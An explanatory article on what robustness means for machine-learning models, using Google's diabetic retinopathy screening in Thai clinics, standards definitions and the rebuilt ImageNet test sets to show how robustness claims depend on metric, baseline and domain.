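# Robustness of machine-learning models: what it means and what robustness metrics are for

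## What is being compared when a model is called robust?

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to maintain its performance on data unlike the data it learned from or normally receives. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its performance is how well it does its task, measured by a stated quantity such as the share of correct answers. A robustness metric is a number that measures how far that performance holds up. Researchers and standards bodies define robustness somewhat differently, but every definition involves a comparison. A screening programme for eye disease in Thailand illustrates how such a comparison works and how easily it goes wrong.

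### The Thai screening study

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Usually, a nurse photographs the patient's eyes and sends the photos to a specialist elsewhere, who may take ten weeks to answer. Google built a deep-learning model (one that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations) to give a result in under ten minutes.

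Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had already tested the model on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. It identified 97% of the images that showed disease serious enough for referral, while the programme's own graders identified under three quarters. It correctly cleared 96% of the images without such disease, slightly fewer than the graders' 98%. A panel of specialists had rechecked only part of the set, and when the researchers adjusted for that, their estimates for the model fell to 86% of images with such disease and 93% of those without it.

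After the model was deployed, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The visits took place over eight months, and lighting varied between clinics (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Some photographs were blurred or had dark patches. Many clinics had no room suited to taking better ones (*AI in the "Real World"*, 2020), and the developers had trained the model on high-quality images. They had also designed the software to reject any image below a minimum quality, to guard against wrong answers. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of the images were rejected, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. *Testing of Deep Learning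 Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) gives the figure as 21%. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

The figure above 90% is the share of correct readings among photographs good enough to read, while the 79% is the share of photographs that got any reading, so the two should not be reported as a fall from one to the other. The 2019 test could not have revealed the problem of rejected images, because Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had left out the unreadable images before scoring, which they acknowledge may have inflated the result. They do report that the local grader, the algorithm or both had judged 4,595 of 29,943 images ungradable, which is about 15%. The algorithm alone can therefore have rejected at most 15% of the stored images, compared with 21% in the clinics. If Google kept the same quality limit in both places, rejections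 rose by around six percentage points or more.

It is less clear whether the extra rejections were errors. Nurses often believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* describes the images as acceptable to human readers. But when specialists reviewed a sample of the stored images on which the local grader and the algorithm had disagreed about readability, they agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time. Some of the clinic rejections were therefore probably justified, although those patients still lost a day's work.

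A claim of robustness needs two measurements of the same quantity and a statement of what changed between them. The first measurement is the standard for judging the second, and the data used for it are the baseline data. Without a second measurement, "97% on Thai images" is a claim about performance only.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, and error rate is one minus accuracy. For a model that flags patients as ill, precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients the model flags. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They usually add specificity, the share of healthy patients the model clears.

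The choice among these can determine whether a model looks robust. In the 2019 data, disease at the referral level made up about 32% of cases in one Thai health region and about 6% in another. Suppose a hypothetical model has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both regions and screens 1,000 patients in each.

| Illustration (invented model) | Region with 32% disease | Region with 6% disease |
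|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 288 of 320 | 54 of 60 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 34 of 680 | 47 of 940 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 89% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 93.4% | 94.7% |

The model's behavior on ill eyes is the same in both regions, as is its behavior on healthy eyes. Yet its precision is much lower in the second region than in the first, while its accuracy is slightly higher. Whether a model "held up" in a new setting therefore depends on the measure, so readers need to know which one was used.

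*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports real figures of this kind from a later trial, which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the Thai programme. For disease that threatened the patient's sight, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 79.2%. The specialists who reread every image as a safety check had a recall of 84.8%. The 2022 figures concern a different grade of disease from the headline 97% of 2019. The nearest match in the 2019 paper, for severe retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina, is a recall of 93.6% and a specificity of 98.2%. The trial's recall is not clearly lower, since its margin of error runs from 87.1% to 95.0%. Its specificity does look lower, at 95.4% with a margin from 94.1% to 96.7%. This comparison is still rough, because the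 2019 figures count single stored images and the trial excluded patients who already had a diagnosis of advanced disease. The difference could therefore come from the clinics or from the mix of patients. The trial also ended in a referral for 31.5% of patients, some because their images were unreadable, and the accuracy figure does not reflect that burden.

The comparison is cleaner for another retinopathy device. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* cites work by Verbraak and colleagues in which the device had a recall of 79.4% in primary care, against 87.2% in its original report. The device and the measure stay the same while the setting changes, so we can call the 7.8-point difference a performance drop, meaning performance on the baseline data minus performance on the changed data. But specificity rose from 90.7% to 93.8%. A device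 that had become less likely to flag any eye, ill or healthy, would produce the same pattern, so the drop in recall does not by itself prove that the device had become worse at distinguishing ill eyes from healthy ones.

### Training, validation, test and operating data

Before building a model, a developer normally splits the available examples into training, validation and test data. The learning procedure uses the training data to set the model's internal values. The developer then uses the validation data to compare versions and settings, for instance to decide how suspicious an image must look before the model flags it. The developer doesn't use the test data until those choices are made.

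The separation matters because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Validation scores can also mislead, though less obviously. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score will tend to keep one that was partly lucky on those particular examples, so the score will overstate how well the model performs on new data. Medical researchers use the word "validation" differently. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues call their study an external validation, they mean a test on a population distinct from the one that supplied the training images.

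Operating data are the inputs a model receives once it is in use. They usually arrive without correct answers, so measuring performance on them takes a lot of work. In the 2022 trial, specialists had to establish the correct answers before anyone could calculate the system's accuracy.

A test score predicts performance on operating data only under the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example, in the test set and in operation, comes from the same underlying source, with the same mixture of cases and conditions. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not make any other more or less likely.

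If the assumption holds and the model errs on a random case from the source with probability e, its error rate on a test set of n cases will typically be within about √(e(1 − e)/n) of e. For a hypothetical model with a 5% error rate on 25,000 test images, that distance is about 0.14 of a percentage point. The model will also err on about 5% of new cases, because they come from the same source. This guarantee is why developers trust large test sets so much.

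If the new photographs come from a dim room that the original source never included, the model has a different error probability there, which the formula does not account for. Another 25,000 well-lit images would narrow the margin of error further but would not help estimate the error probability in the dim room.

Real data can violate both parts of the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed. The 2019 set held nearly 30,000 images from 7,517 patients, about four per patient, and two photographs of the same person are not independent. Applying the formula to the number of images would overstate how much the researchers knew. The cases also were not identically distributed across the country, since the model's recall ranged from 89% in one health region to 99% in another. Even with perfect lighting, the national figure of 97% would have been too high an estimate for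 a clinic in the region with the lowest recall.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the training data and that of the data a model receives later. For example, one occurs when a family with small children buys a smart speaker trained on adult voices. High voices and half-formed words are more common than in the training data, though no single recording is defective.

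A perturbation is a specified change to an input. For example, a tester can imitate the effect of a thumbprint on a phone's lens by applying a fixed amount of blur to stored pictures. This allows a direct comparison because each picture exists both with and without the blur.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. A spammer who writes "fr3e" instead of "free" is making one, hoping the spam filter will miss a word that people can still read.

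The Thai clinics faced a distribution shift. Nobody was trying to defeat the software, and nobody had specified how dark the pictures would be. A developer could have darkened stored photographs by a fixed amount beforehand and counted how many the software rejected. This test might have warned of the problem, but it would have covered only the darkness, not the blur, hurry or cramped rooms that came with it.

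A shift in the data does not always make a model perform worse. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* also cites a retinopathy model by Ting and colleagues that had a specificity of 91.6% on its primary dataset and between 73.3% and 92.2% on ten further datasets from several ethnic groups. Its specificity was therefore slightly higher on at least one of the further datasets than on the primary one. Because the results varied this much, "new data" is too vague a description of a change to support any general claim about the model.

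The people who supply the input may also change. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When the prompting changed, with volunteers asking for help in their own words, the results were worse than those of a Google search.

Some limit on the range of changes is necessary, since no model performs well on everything. That limit is the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions for which a system is intended. If a retinal model fails on photographs of knees, that is not a robustness problem, because such photographs are outside its domain of use. Failure in poorly lit screening rooms does count as one, because Google intended its system for use in clinics.

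### Who makes the comparison, and for what decision

Developers and clinic staff could respond to the rejected photographs in different ways. A developer could train the model on darker images, or lower the minimum image quality, which would reduce rejections but produce more wrong readings. Beede's team changed the procedure around the model. Previously, every patient with an ungradable image had gone straight to an ophthalmologist. Under the new procedure, eye specialists reviewed these images alongside the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the model's performance. Other problems also lay outside the model. The software sent each picture over the internet for processing, and MIT Technology Review's article quotes a nurse who complained of slow internet and of screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

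Four kinds of user need robustness metrics, each at a different stage in the life of a system. The developer trains and changes the model. The system designer chooses a model and builds it into a larger system, such as a screening service. The security assessor tests whether an attacker can make the model or the system fail, working from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The end user is the person or organisation that relies on the output. The last column of the table illustrates each decision with an example from eye screening.

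| Stage | User | Decision | In eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developer | What to change in the model, and whether a change has helped | Whether to add dim photographs to the training data |
| Selection | System designer | Which model to use, and what to build around it | Which model suits the clinics' cameras and rooms, and who reviews rejected images |
| Assessment | Security assessor | Whether the system withstands the attacks in the threat model | Whether someone could alter an image so that disease goes unnoticed |
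| Deployment | End user | When to rely on an output and when to seek another opinion | Whether a nurse can send a patient home on a clear result |

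## How is robustness defined, and where do the definitions disagree?

Statisticians and software engineers used the term "robust" before machine-learning researchers did, and the two groups meant different things by it. Current machine-learning definitions borrow from both. Most require something to stay roughly the same while something else changes, but they differ on what must stay the same, what changes, and whether the model must perform well to begin with.

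### Two older meanings

George Box introduced the word "robustness" into statistics in 1953. Many statistical tests assume that the data follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, but real data often don't. Box called a test robust if its results stayed roughly right when that assumption failed. Peter Huber, who developed much of the later theory, described robustness as insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions. For example, the measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and a median (the middle value) of 10. If a clerk types the last one as 112, the mean jumps to 30 but the median stays at 10, so only the median is robust to this error.

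Software engineers defined robustness with program crashes in mind. In 2010, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE jointly defined it as the degree to which a system or component can "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. The definition appears in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering. An invalid input is one the program was never meant to process, such as letters in a date field. A program that responds with an error message and keeps running is functioning correctly.

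Whether the Thai screening software counts as robust depends on the definition. Software that refuses a dark photograph rather than guessing arguably meets the 2010 definition. But if performance is measured by the share of patients who get a reading, the same refusals lower it. The 2010 definition doesn't account for that loss because it has no baseline. Two other definitions in the same glossary, by Scott Jackson and John Brtis (both 2016), are closer to the machine-learning sense because they refer to resisting degradation, which implies an earlier and better level.

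### "Any circumstances"

ISO and IEC jointly publish most of the formal definitions for AI. Their *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broad enough to cover hardware failure too.

No model could satisfy this definition taken literally. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out that every model's performance drops on some data. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Anyone who calls a model robust under the 2021 definition must therefore have a narrower range of data in mind, but the definition doesn't require them to state it.

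ISO/IEC's *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes a definition of robustness that refers to "any condition", then gives a narrower version for each type of task. A classifier should consistently categorize known inputs and "inputs within a certain range". A system that solves problems should still have an effective solution after an "acceptable change" to the problem. Only the version for interpolation, the estimation of values between known ones, keeps the word "any", and it applies only to valid inputs.

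The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses weaker wording in its AI Risk Management Framework, which defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances". Almost any model can meet that definition, since performing well under two kinds of lighting could count as a variety of circumstances.

The definitions also differ in their standard of comparison. ISO/IEC's 2021 report contrasts performance on atypical data with performance on the data expected in typical operations. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a later part of the same series, still in draft, takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) and keeps the phrase "any circumstances". But for robustness to distribution shift, it refers to data that differ statistically from the training data.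 Training data and typical operating data can differ greatly. A dim photograph was atypical of the Thai model's training data but ordinary in some of the clinics.

The 2025 draft also applies the term "robustness" outside the domain of use. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare words test the recogniser's robustness within the domain, while Austrian German tests it outside the domain. A poor result on Austrian German is not a defect in the product, but it would be useful to a buyer in Austria. The draft also counts a changed mix of familiar inputs as outside the domain. If the designers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, the measured performance can change even though the designers expected both kinds of voice.

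Finally, the draft allows for robustness that does not come from the model. A system can detect a condition it handles badly and pass control to a human operator. The tester then measures how accurately the system detects the condition. By this definition, a screening service could be robust even if its model is not, provided that people take over the difficult cases in time.

| Source | What has to hold | Despite what | Compared with what |
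|---|---|---|---|
| Box and Huber | The conclusion of a statistical method | Small deviations from its assumptions | The result when the assumptions are true |
| ISO, IEC and IEEE, in SEBoK | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs, stressful environments | No earlier level |
| ISO/IEC, 2020, on classifiers | Consistent classification | Inputs within a certain range | Known inputs |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Data of typical operations |
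| NIST | Level of performance | A variety of circumstances | The level being maintained, not specified further |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 draft, performance test | Performance, to within a threshold | Stated perturbations or other domains | Performance in expected conditions |

### Reliability, resilience and stability

People often use three related terms in place of robustness. Reliability, as ISO/IEC defined it in 2020, is the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specific period. A classifier that works as specified every day for a year is reliable. Resilience is the ability to recover quickly after an incident, such as when a classifier is running again ten minutes after a power cut. Stability, in the ISO/IEC draft of 2025, is the ability to produce an unchanged output when the input changes in a specified way. A classifier that gives the same answer when a nurse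 tilts the camera slightly is stable, even if the answer is wrong both times.

Standards writers disagree about how robustness, reliability and resilience are related. In the 2020 overview, robustness includes both reliability and resilience. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, instead makes robustness one component of reliability, according to ISO/IEC (2023), the part of the neural-network series on mathematical proof. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary from which NIST took its definition, lists all three as separate characteristics. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "reliable" alone whether a supplier has shown that a product is robust. In the sense of 25059 the supplier has, but under the 2020 overview the supplier may have shown only part of what robustness requires.

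### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote look for a structure common to all these uses. They argue that "this model is robust" is incomplete, like "this town is north". To complete it, a speaker must supply four things.

The target is whatever is supposed to stay stable. The modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers, and the tolerance is the amount by which the target may move before the claim fails. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, the condition is

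d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is some measure of the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to the value m and leaves the rest alone, as in an experiment.

Their running example is an image classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital group uses three makes of X-ray machine and wants to know whether the classifier will work on all of them. The target is recall, the modifier is the machine, the domain is the three makes, and the group sets the tolerance at 4 percentage points. The test might go as follows, with invented figures.

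| Illustration (invented classifier) | Recall | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Machine used for the baseline data | 92% | – |
| Make A | 91% | 1 point |
| Make B | 89% | 3 points |
| Make C | 86% | 6 points |

The classifier is not robust, because the condition must hold for every make and it fails for Make C. This is so even though the average distance of 3.3 points is within the tolerance, and it would be so even if only one clinic owned a Make C machine. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimation, which weights each scenario by its likelihood and can therefore look reassuring when the worst case is rare. If the group sells its Make C machines or raises the tolerance to 6 points, the classifier becomes robust without any change to the model. This is a good reason to ask for the domain and the tolerance whenever someone reports that a model is robust.

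Because the formula uses a distance, which is normally the same in both directions, a make on which recall rose from 92% to 98% would also break the tolerance. That makes sense if the hospital needs predictable behaviour, for instance to plan how many specialists to assign to follow-up. Most users, though, care only about losses and would replace the distance with the drop in performance, which is negative when performance improves.

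The "do" in the formula means that testing the claim requires changing the machine while keeping the patients comparable. If one hospital uses Make A and another uses Make C, the difference between their results may come from the machines or from the patients. Freiesleben and Grote argue that causal language is appropriate even though a model is a mathematical function, because testers experiment on physical systems that run the function. They add that a causal description still works, though it is a little cumbersome, where the relation is purely mathematical.

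Four quite different claims about the same X-ray classifier fit the scheme.

| Concern | Target | Modifier | Example of a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Recall in use | X-ray machine | The makes a hospital owns |
| Attack | Accuracy in use | Pixels of the image | Alterations too small for a person to see |
| Side effects of the model | Accuracy in use | Which patients come | High-risk patients avoid a hospital that uses the model to decide who gets treated first |
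| Explanation | A map of the areas that influenced the answer | Pixels of the image | Small amounts of random noise |

The modifier can also be something earlier, such as the training method or the amount of training data, as long as it comes before the target in the process of building and using the model. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing robustness, which means keeping the model fixed and varying the conditions, from improving it, which means keeping the conditions fixed and varying how the model is built.

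### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the scheme to two questions for people who run tests: robustness of what, and robustness to what? They did so because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't define robustness in measurable terms. They also found that researchers use the word in incompatible ways. In computer vision, it has meant performance on manipulated images and resistance to attack, but also performance on held-out test data, which involves no change of conditions. For programs that classify text, one group defined robustness as the largest "safe radius" within which substituting words cannot change the answer. Others used the word to mean that a model tolerates errors in its internal values.

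On this view, robustness always means robustness of performance, but the right measure of performance depends on the application. For a filter that selects videos safe for children, precision matters most, because it is better to hide some harmless videos than to show a harmful one. A shop that wants to detect thieves may prefer recall and accept false alarms. A drop in recall would therefore be more serious for the shop than for the video filter.

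Answering "to what" requires a list of specific changes, and "dissimilar inputs" is too vague. The right list depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Relevant changes include blur, noise and bad weather for images, and typing errors, substituted words and changes of style for text. For the Thai model, the two answers might have been "recall for disease that needs referral" and "the light in the screening rooms of these eleven clinics".

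The two questions leave out some of what Freiesleben and Grote cover. "Of what" corresponds to the target but covers only performance, so it leaves out the stability of an explanation. "To what" combines the modifier and the domain but covers only changes to the input, so it leaves out hardware failure and the errors in internal values that Tamponi and colleagues list in their own survey. The tolerance becomes a threshold that depends on the risks of the application. For someone testing a medical classifier, the easier procedure is worth the small omissions. Someone who must show that a system keeps working with a failing sensor or a damaged chip would do better with Freiesleben and Grote's full scheme.

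### Is a consistently bad model robust?

Under some definitions, a model can be robust and still perform badly. In one test in the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold that the testers set beforehand. With a threshold of 5 points, a hypothetical model that falls from 95% accuracy to 88% would fail, while one that falls from 60% to 58% would pass, although the first is far more accurate in both conditions. A program that answers "no COVID" to every X-ray would show no drop at all, because its recall is 0% and its specificity 100% whichever machine took the X-ray.

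The formula in *Beyond generalization* leads to the same conclusion, since it limits only how far the target moves. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this conclusion by arguing that it makes sense to analyse robustness only once a model performs sufficiently well. If a model performs badly on new data of the kind it learned from, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Tamponi and colleagues likewise assume a trained and tested system with an established level of performance. The 2010 software definition needs no such precondition because it requires correct functioning, which excludes a program that is usually wrong.

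One argument for keeping the definition as it is is that quality and stability are different properties, and a developer needs to know which one is lacking. A classifier with a recall of 70% in dim rooms may perform just as poorly in bright rooms, or it may perform very well there and get worse only when the light drops. These two problems have different remedies, and a definition that merged quality and stability would not distinguish between them.

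A definition can set a floor on baseline performance separately from the limit on the drop, which keeps both visible. If baseline performance is at least f and the drop is at most α, performance under every tested change is at least f − α. With a floor of 90% and a tolerance of 4 points, a hospital can count on at least 86% within the domain, apart from sampling error. A limit on the drop alone gives no such minimum, however small the drop. Most people who hear that a model is robust take that as a reason to rely on it, so any claim made to them should include the floor, although a developer comparing two versions of a model doesn't need it.

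### When the correct answer changes too

A model is often called robust when small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Tamponi and colleagues consider this definition too abstract to use because it doesn't specify what counts as small or which output matters. Even if it did, it would not account for small input changes that change the correct answer.

Suppose two X-rays are identical except that one shows a faint haze in a lung, which is the sign of disease. A model that keeps its answer through every change of that size must give both images the same answer, so it misreads one of them. Better training cannot prevent this, because no single answer is correct for both images. A reasonable definition therefore requires a constant output only for changes too small, or of the wrong kind, to alter the correct answer.

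| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Right, if the first answer was right | Excessive sensitivity |
| Correct answer changes | Excessive invariance | Right, if the new answer is right |

Most research on adversarial examples concerns excessive sensitivity, where an alteration that should make no difference changes the model's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues studied excessive invariance, where the model keeps its answer after an alteration that should change it. They took image classifiers that other researchers had trained, or even mathematically certified, to keep their answers under any alteration below a given size. They then made alterations below that size that changed what the picture showed, according to human judges.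 The classifiers kept their old answers, as the shorthand definition of robustness requires, even though those answers were now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defences against excessive sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse.

Freiesleben and Grote mention methods that explain a model's answer by mapping the parts of an image that supposedly influenced it. Researchers found that these maps can stay much the same when the model itself changes. This robustness is a fault, because an explanation of a model ought to depend on the model. When investigators tested a model that predicts acute kidney failure, they altered the weight of diagnostic markers to check that the prediction tracked clinically meaningful information, so a prediction that never changed would have been a bad sign.

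Defining robustness as stable performance rather than stable output avoids this problem. Each altered input is then scored against its own correct answer, which someone has to establish. Testing for stable output takes less work because the tester only has to compare two outputs, and the ISO/IEC draft notes that such comparisons work on unlabelled data.

The draft also describes a compromise, which is to specify in advance how the output should respond to each kind of change. For a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, a typing error or an added web address should not change the answer. An added positive phrase should raise the program's confidence that the text is positive (the strict form of the test), or at least not lower it by more than a set amount (the lenient form). A program that ignored its input would pass the first two tests and the lenient form of the third,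 so only the strict form would detect this excessive invariance.

### Is robustness just generalisation?

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on examples it did not learn from. In a 2021 university lecture, *Performance estimation and generalisation*, Kleppe says that a model generalises well if it performs similarly on its training data and on all new data relevant to the intended application. Many people would accept that as a definition of robustness. ISO/IEC nearly merges the two concepts in its 2020 overview, where the example of a robust system is one that can generalise to unknown inputs and does not overfit, meaning it has not learned accidental details of its training examples.

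Freiesleben and Grote reply that "generalisation" usually refers to the i.i.d. case, in which conditions don't change. They regard this kind of generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The Thai model's score on stored photographs was evidence of more than i.i.d. generalisation, since the patients came from a new population, but it wasn't evidence of robustness to poor light.

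It is harder for them to justify preferring "robustness" to "out-of-distribution generalisation", which means good performance on data from a different source. They give three reasons. First, people can use the term out-of-distribution generalisation without stating which other sources the model must handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, while their definition of robustness requires both. Second, out-of-distribution generalisation covers only performance, while robustness can also apply to explanations and single predictions. Third, robustness is a causal notion, so finding that a model is not robust to a change of X-ray machine indicates what a developer might act on.

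The first reason is weaker than it looks, because it only concerns how people use the term. If they name the sources and a tolerance, the two concepts coincide for a target such as accuracy. Kleppe's "all new data relevant for the intended application" already partly specifies a domain. The second reason is sound but doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants to know about recall. The causal reason matters most in practice, because a test that changes one thing at a time shows what caused a difference in results, which a comparison of two hospitals doesn't.

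Freiesleben and Grote also do not fully separate robustness from generalisation. They describe a model with a low test error that performs worse in a similar setting, because the sample was unrepresentative and the model learned a pattern that held only in that sample. In their example, most of the COVID patients in the training data were women, so the model treated pelvis shape as a sign of COVID. They call this a lack of robustness to the way the test data were sampled. Others would call it simply a failure to generalise, and the four-part scheme is broad enough to include it.

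The distinction between robustness and i.i.d. generalisation is clearest when the relation between the evidence and the answer changes. In 2020, a dry cough and a loss of smell were strong signs of COVID. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among patients. A model that had learned the 2020 pattern perfectly would do worse on the later patients, including those whose symptoms closely resembled cases in its training data. More data from 2020 would have improved its i.i.d. generalisation but left it just as dependent on the old symptoms.

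## Which data should performance be compared with?

The size of a performance drop depends on the baseline as well as the changed data. Suppose a retinal model is 84% accurate on photographs taken in dim screening rooms, and a health service wants to know how much the dim light lowers its accuracy. The service could compare that figure with the model's accuracy on its training images, on test images the developer held back, or on photographs from typical clinics.

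| Illustration (invented model) | Accuracy on baseline | Drop to 84% in dim rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99% | 15 points |
| Held-out test images | 95% | 11 points |
| Photographs from typical clinics | 91% | 7 points |

The model performs equally well in the dim rooms in all three rows. The 4-point drop from the training images to the test images reflects overfitting, since both sets come from the same source and the model has seen only the training images. The next 4-point drop, from the test images to the typical clinics, reflects a distribution shift, because the clinics have different cameras and patients from the original source. Only the last 7 points, between the typical clinics and the dim rooms, come from the departure from normal use.

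Some researchers compare performance with the training data. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as consistency between a model's training errors and its test errors when the environment changes. A drop measured this way mixes all three causes, and a developer can shrink it without making the model more accurate in the new environment. For example, if stopping training early lowers accuracy on the training images to 95% and changes nothing else, the drop to the dim rooms shrinks from 15 points to 11.

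Held-out test data avoid that problem, and most published comparisons use them. But the 11-point drop still includes 4 points that the model would lose in any typical clinic. The 7-point figure is the relevant one for a nurse deciding whether a dim room matters. It is also the hardest to obtain, because clinic photographs come without correct answers. Accuracy can be estimated without them, but this requires extra assumptions.

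### Inside and outside the domain of use

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires the baseline data for normal conditions to represent the domain where the model will be used, regardless of what data the model was trained on. In the draft's example of a German speech recogniser, noise is an in-domain change and Austrian German is an out-of-domain change.

| Illustration (invented recogniser): share of words recognised | Quiet recording | Background noise |
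|---|---|---|
| German as spoken in Germany | 95% | 90% |
| Austrian German | 82% | 74% |

The drop is 5 points for noise, which is in-domain, and 13 points for quiet Austrian speech, which is out-of-domain. Under the draft, testers can look at one other domain, several (such as Austrian and Swiss German), or every form of German, including those spoken in Belgium, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein.

Whether a result counts as in-domain depends on how the model is used. If a hospital in Vienna adopts the recogniser for its own staff, Austrian German becomes the domain of use and 82% becomes the baseline. Noise then lowers the score by 8 points, which is an in-domain drop. The supplier's figure of 5 points was correct for Germany but would mislead the hospital.

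A changed mix of speakers, which the draft also treats as out-of-domain, can even raise a recogniser's score when the recogniser has not improved. Suppose it gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's. Its score rises from 90% with equal numbers of each to 93% with 80% men, although it handles every voice as before. Separate scores for men and women would show that its accuracy had not changed for either group.

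A tester can add noise to a recording and compare a model's performance on the two versions. A dialect such as Austrian German can't be added this way, so the tester has to collect two separate data sets, which the draft requires to differ mainly in dialect. This requirement is hard to meet, as a group of researchers found when they tried to collect a second data set that did not differ from the first at all.

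### What happened when researchers rebuilt two test sets

By 2019, image researchers had been using the same two test sets for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They had based thousands of design choices on scores on these sets, so the models might have adapted to those particular pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in the same way as the old ones (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

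The researchers took new pictures from the original sources. The CIFAR-10 pictures came from a larger picture collection, and the ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, limited to photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team paid online workers to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team chose new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. The finished sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

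Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking of the models barely changed. The top ImageNet model slipped to third place and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet, a well-known older model, was 64th on both sets. The new accuracy was also easy to predict from the old one. For ImageNet, the relation was roughly

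new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

ResNet-152, a widely used model, scored 78.3% on the old set. The formula predicts 66.7% on the new one, and it scored 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The new set may contain harder pictures by chance, but with 10,000 pictures that accounts for about 1 point at most. Adaptation to the old test pictures may have inflated the old scores. The new pictures may also come from a slightly different distribution, despite the care taken.

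The rankings are evidence against adaptation. Later models lost less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier models did, whereas adaptation should have made them lose more, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on the old pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not rule out adaptation that causes the same drop in accuracy for every model.

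That left a difference in the pictures as the most likely explanation, and the researchers showed that a small difference was enough. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how they used the workers' selections.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
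| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for each picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A developer who had built only the last version would have concluded that the models did slightly better on new data.

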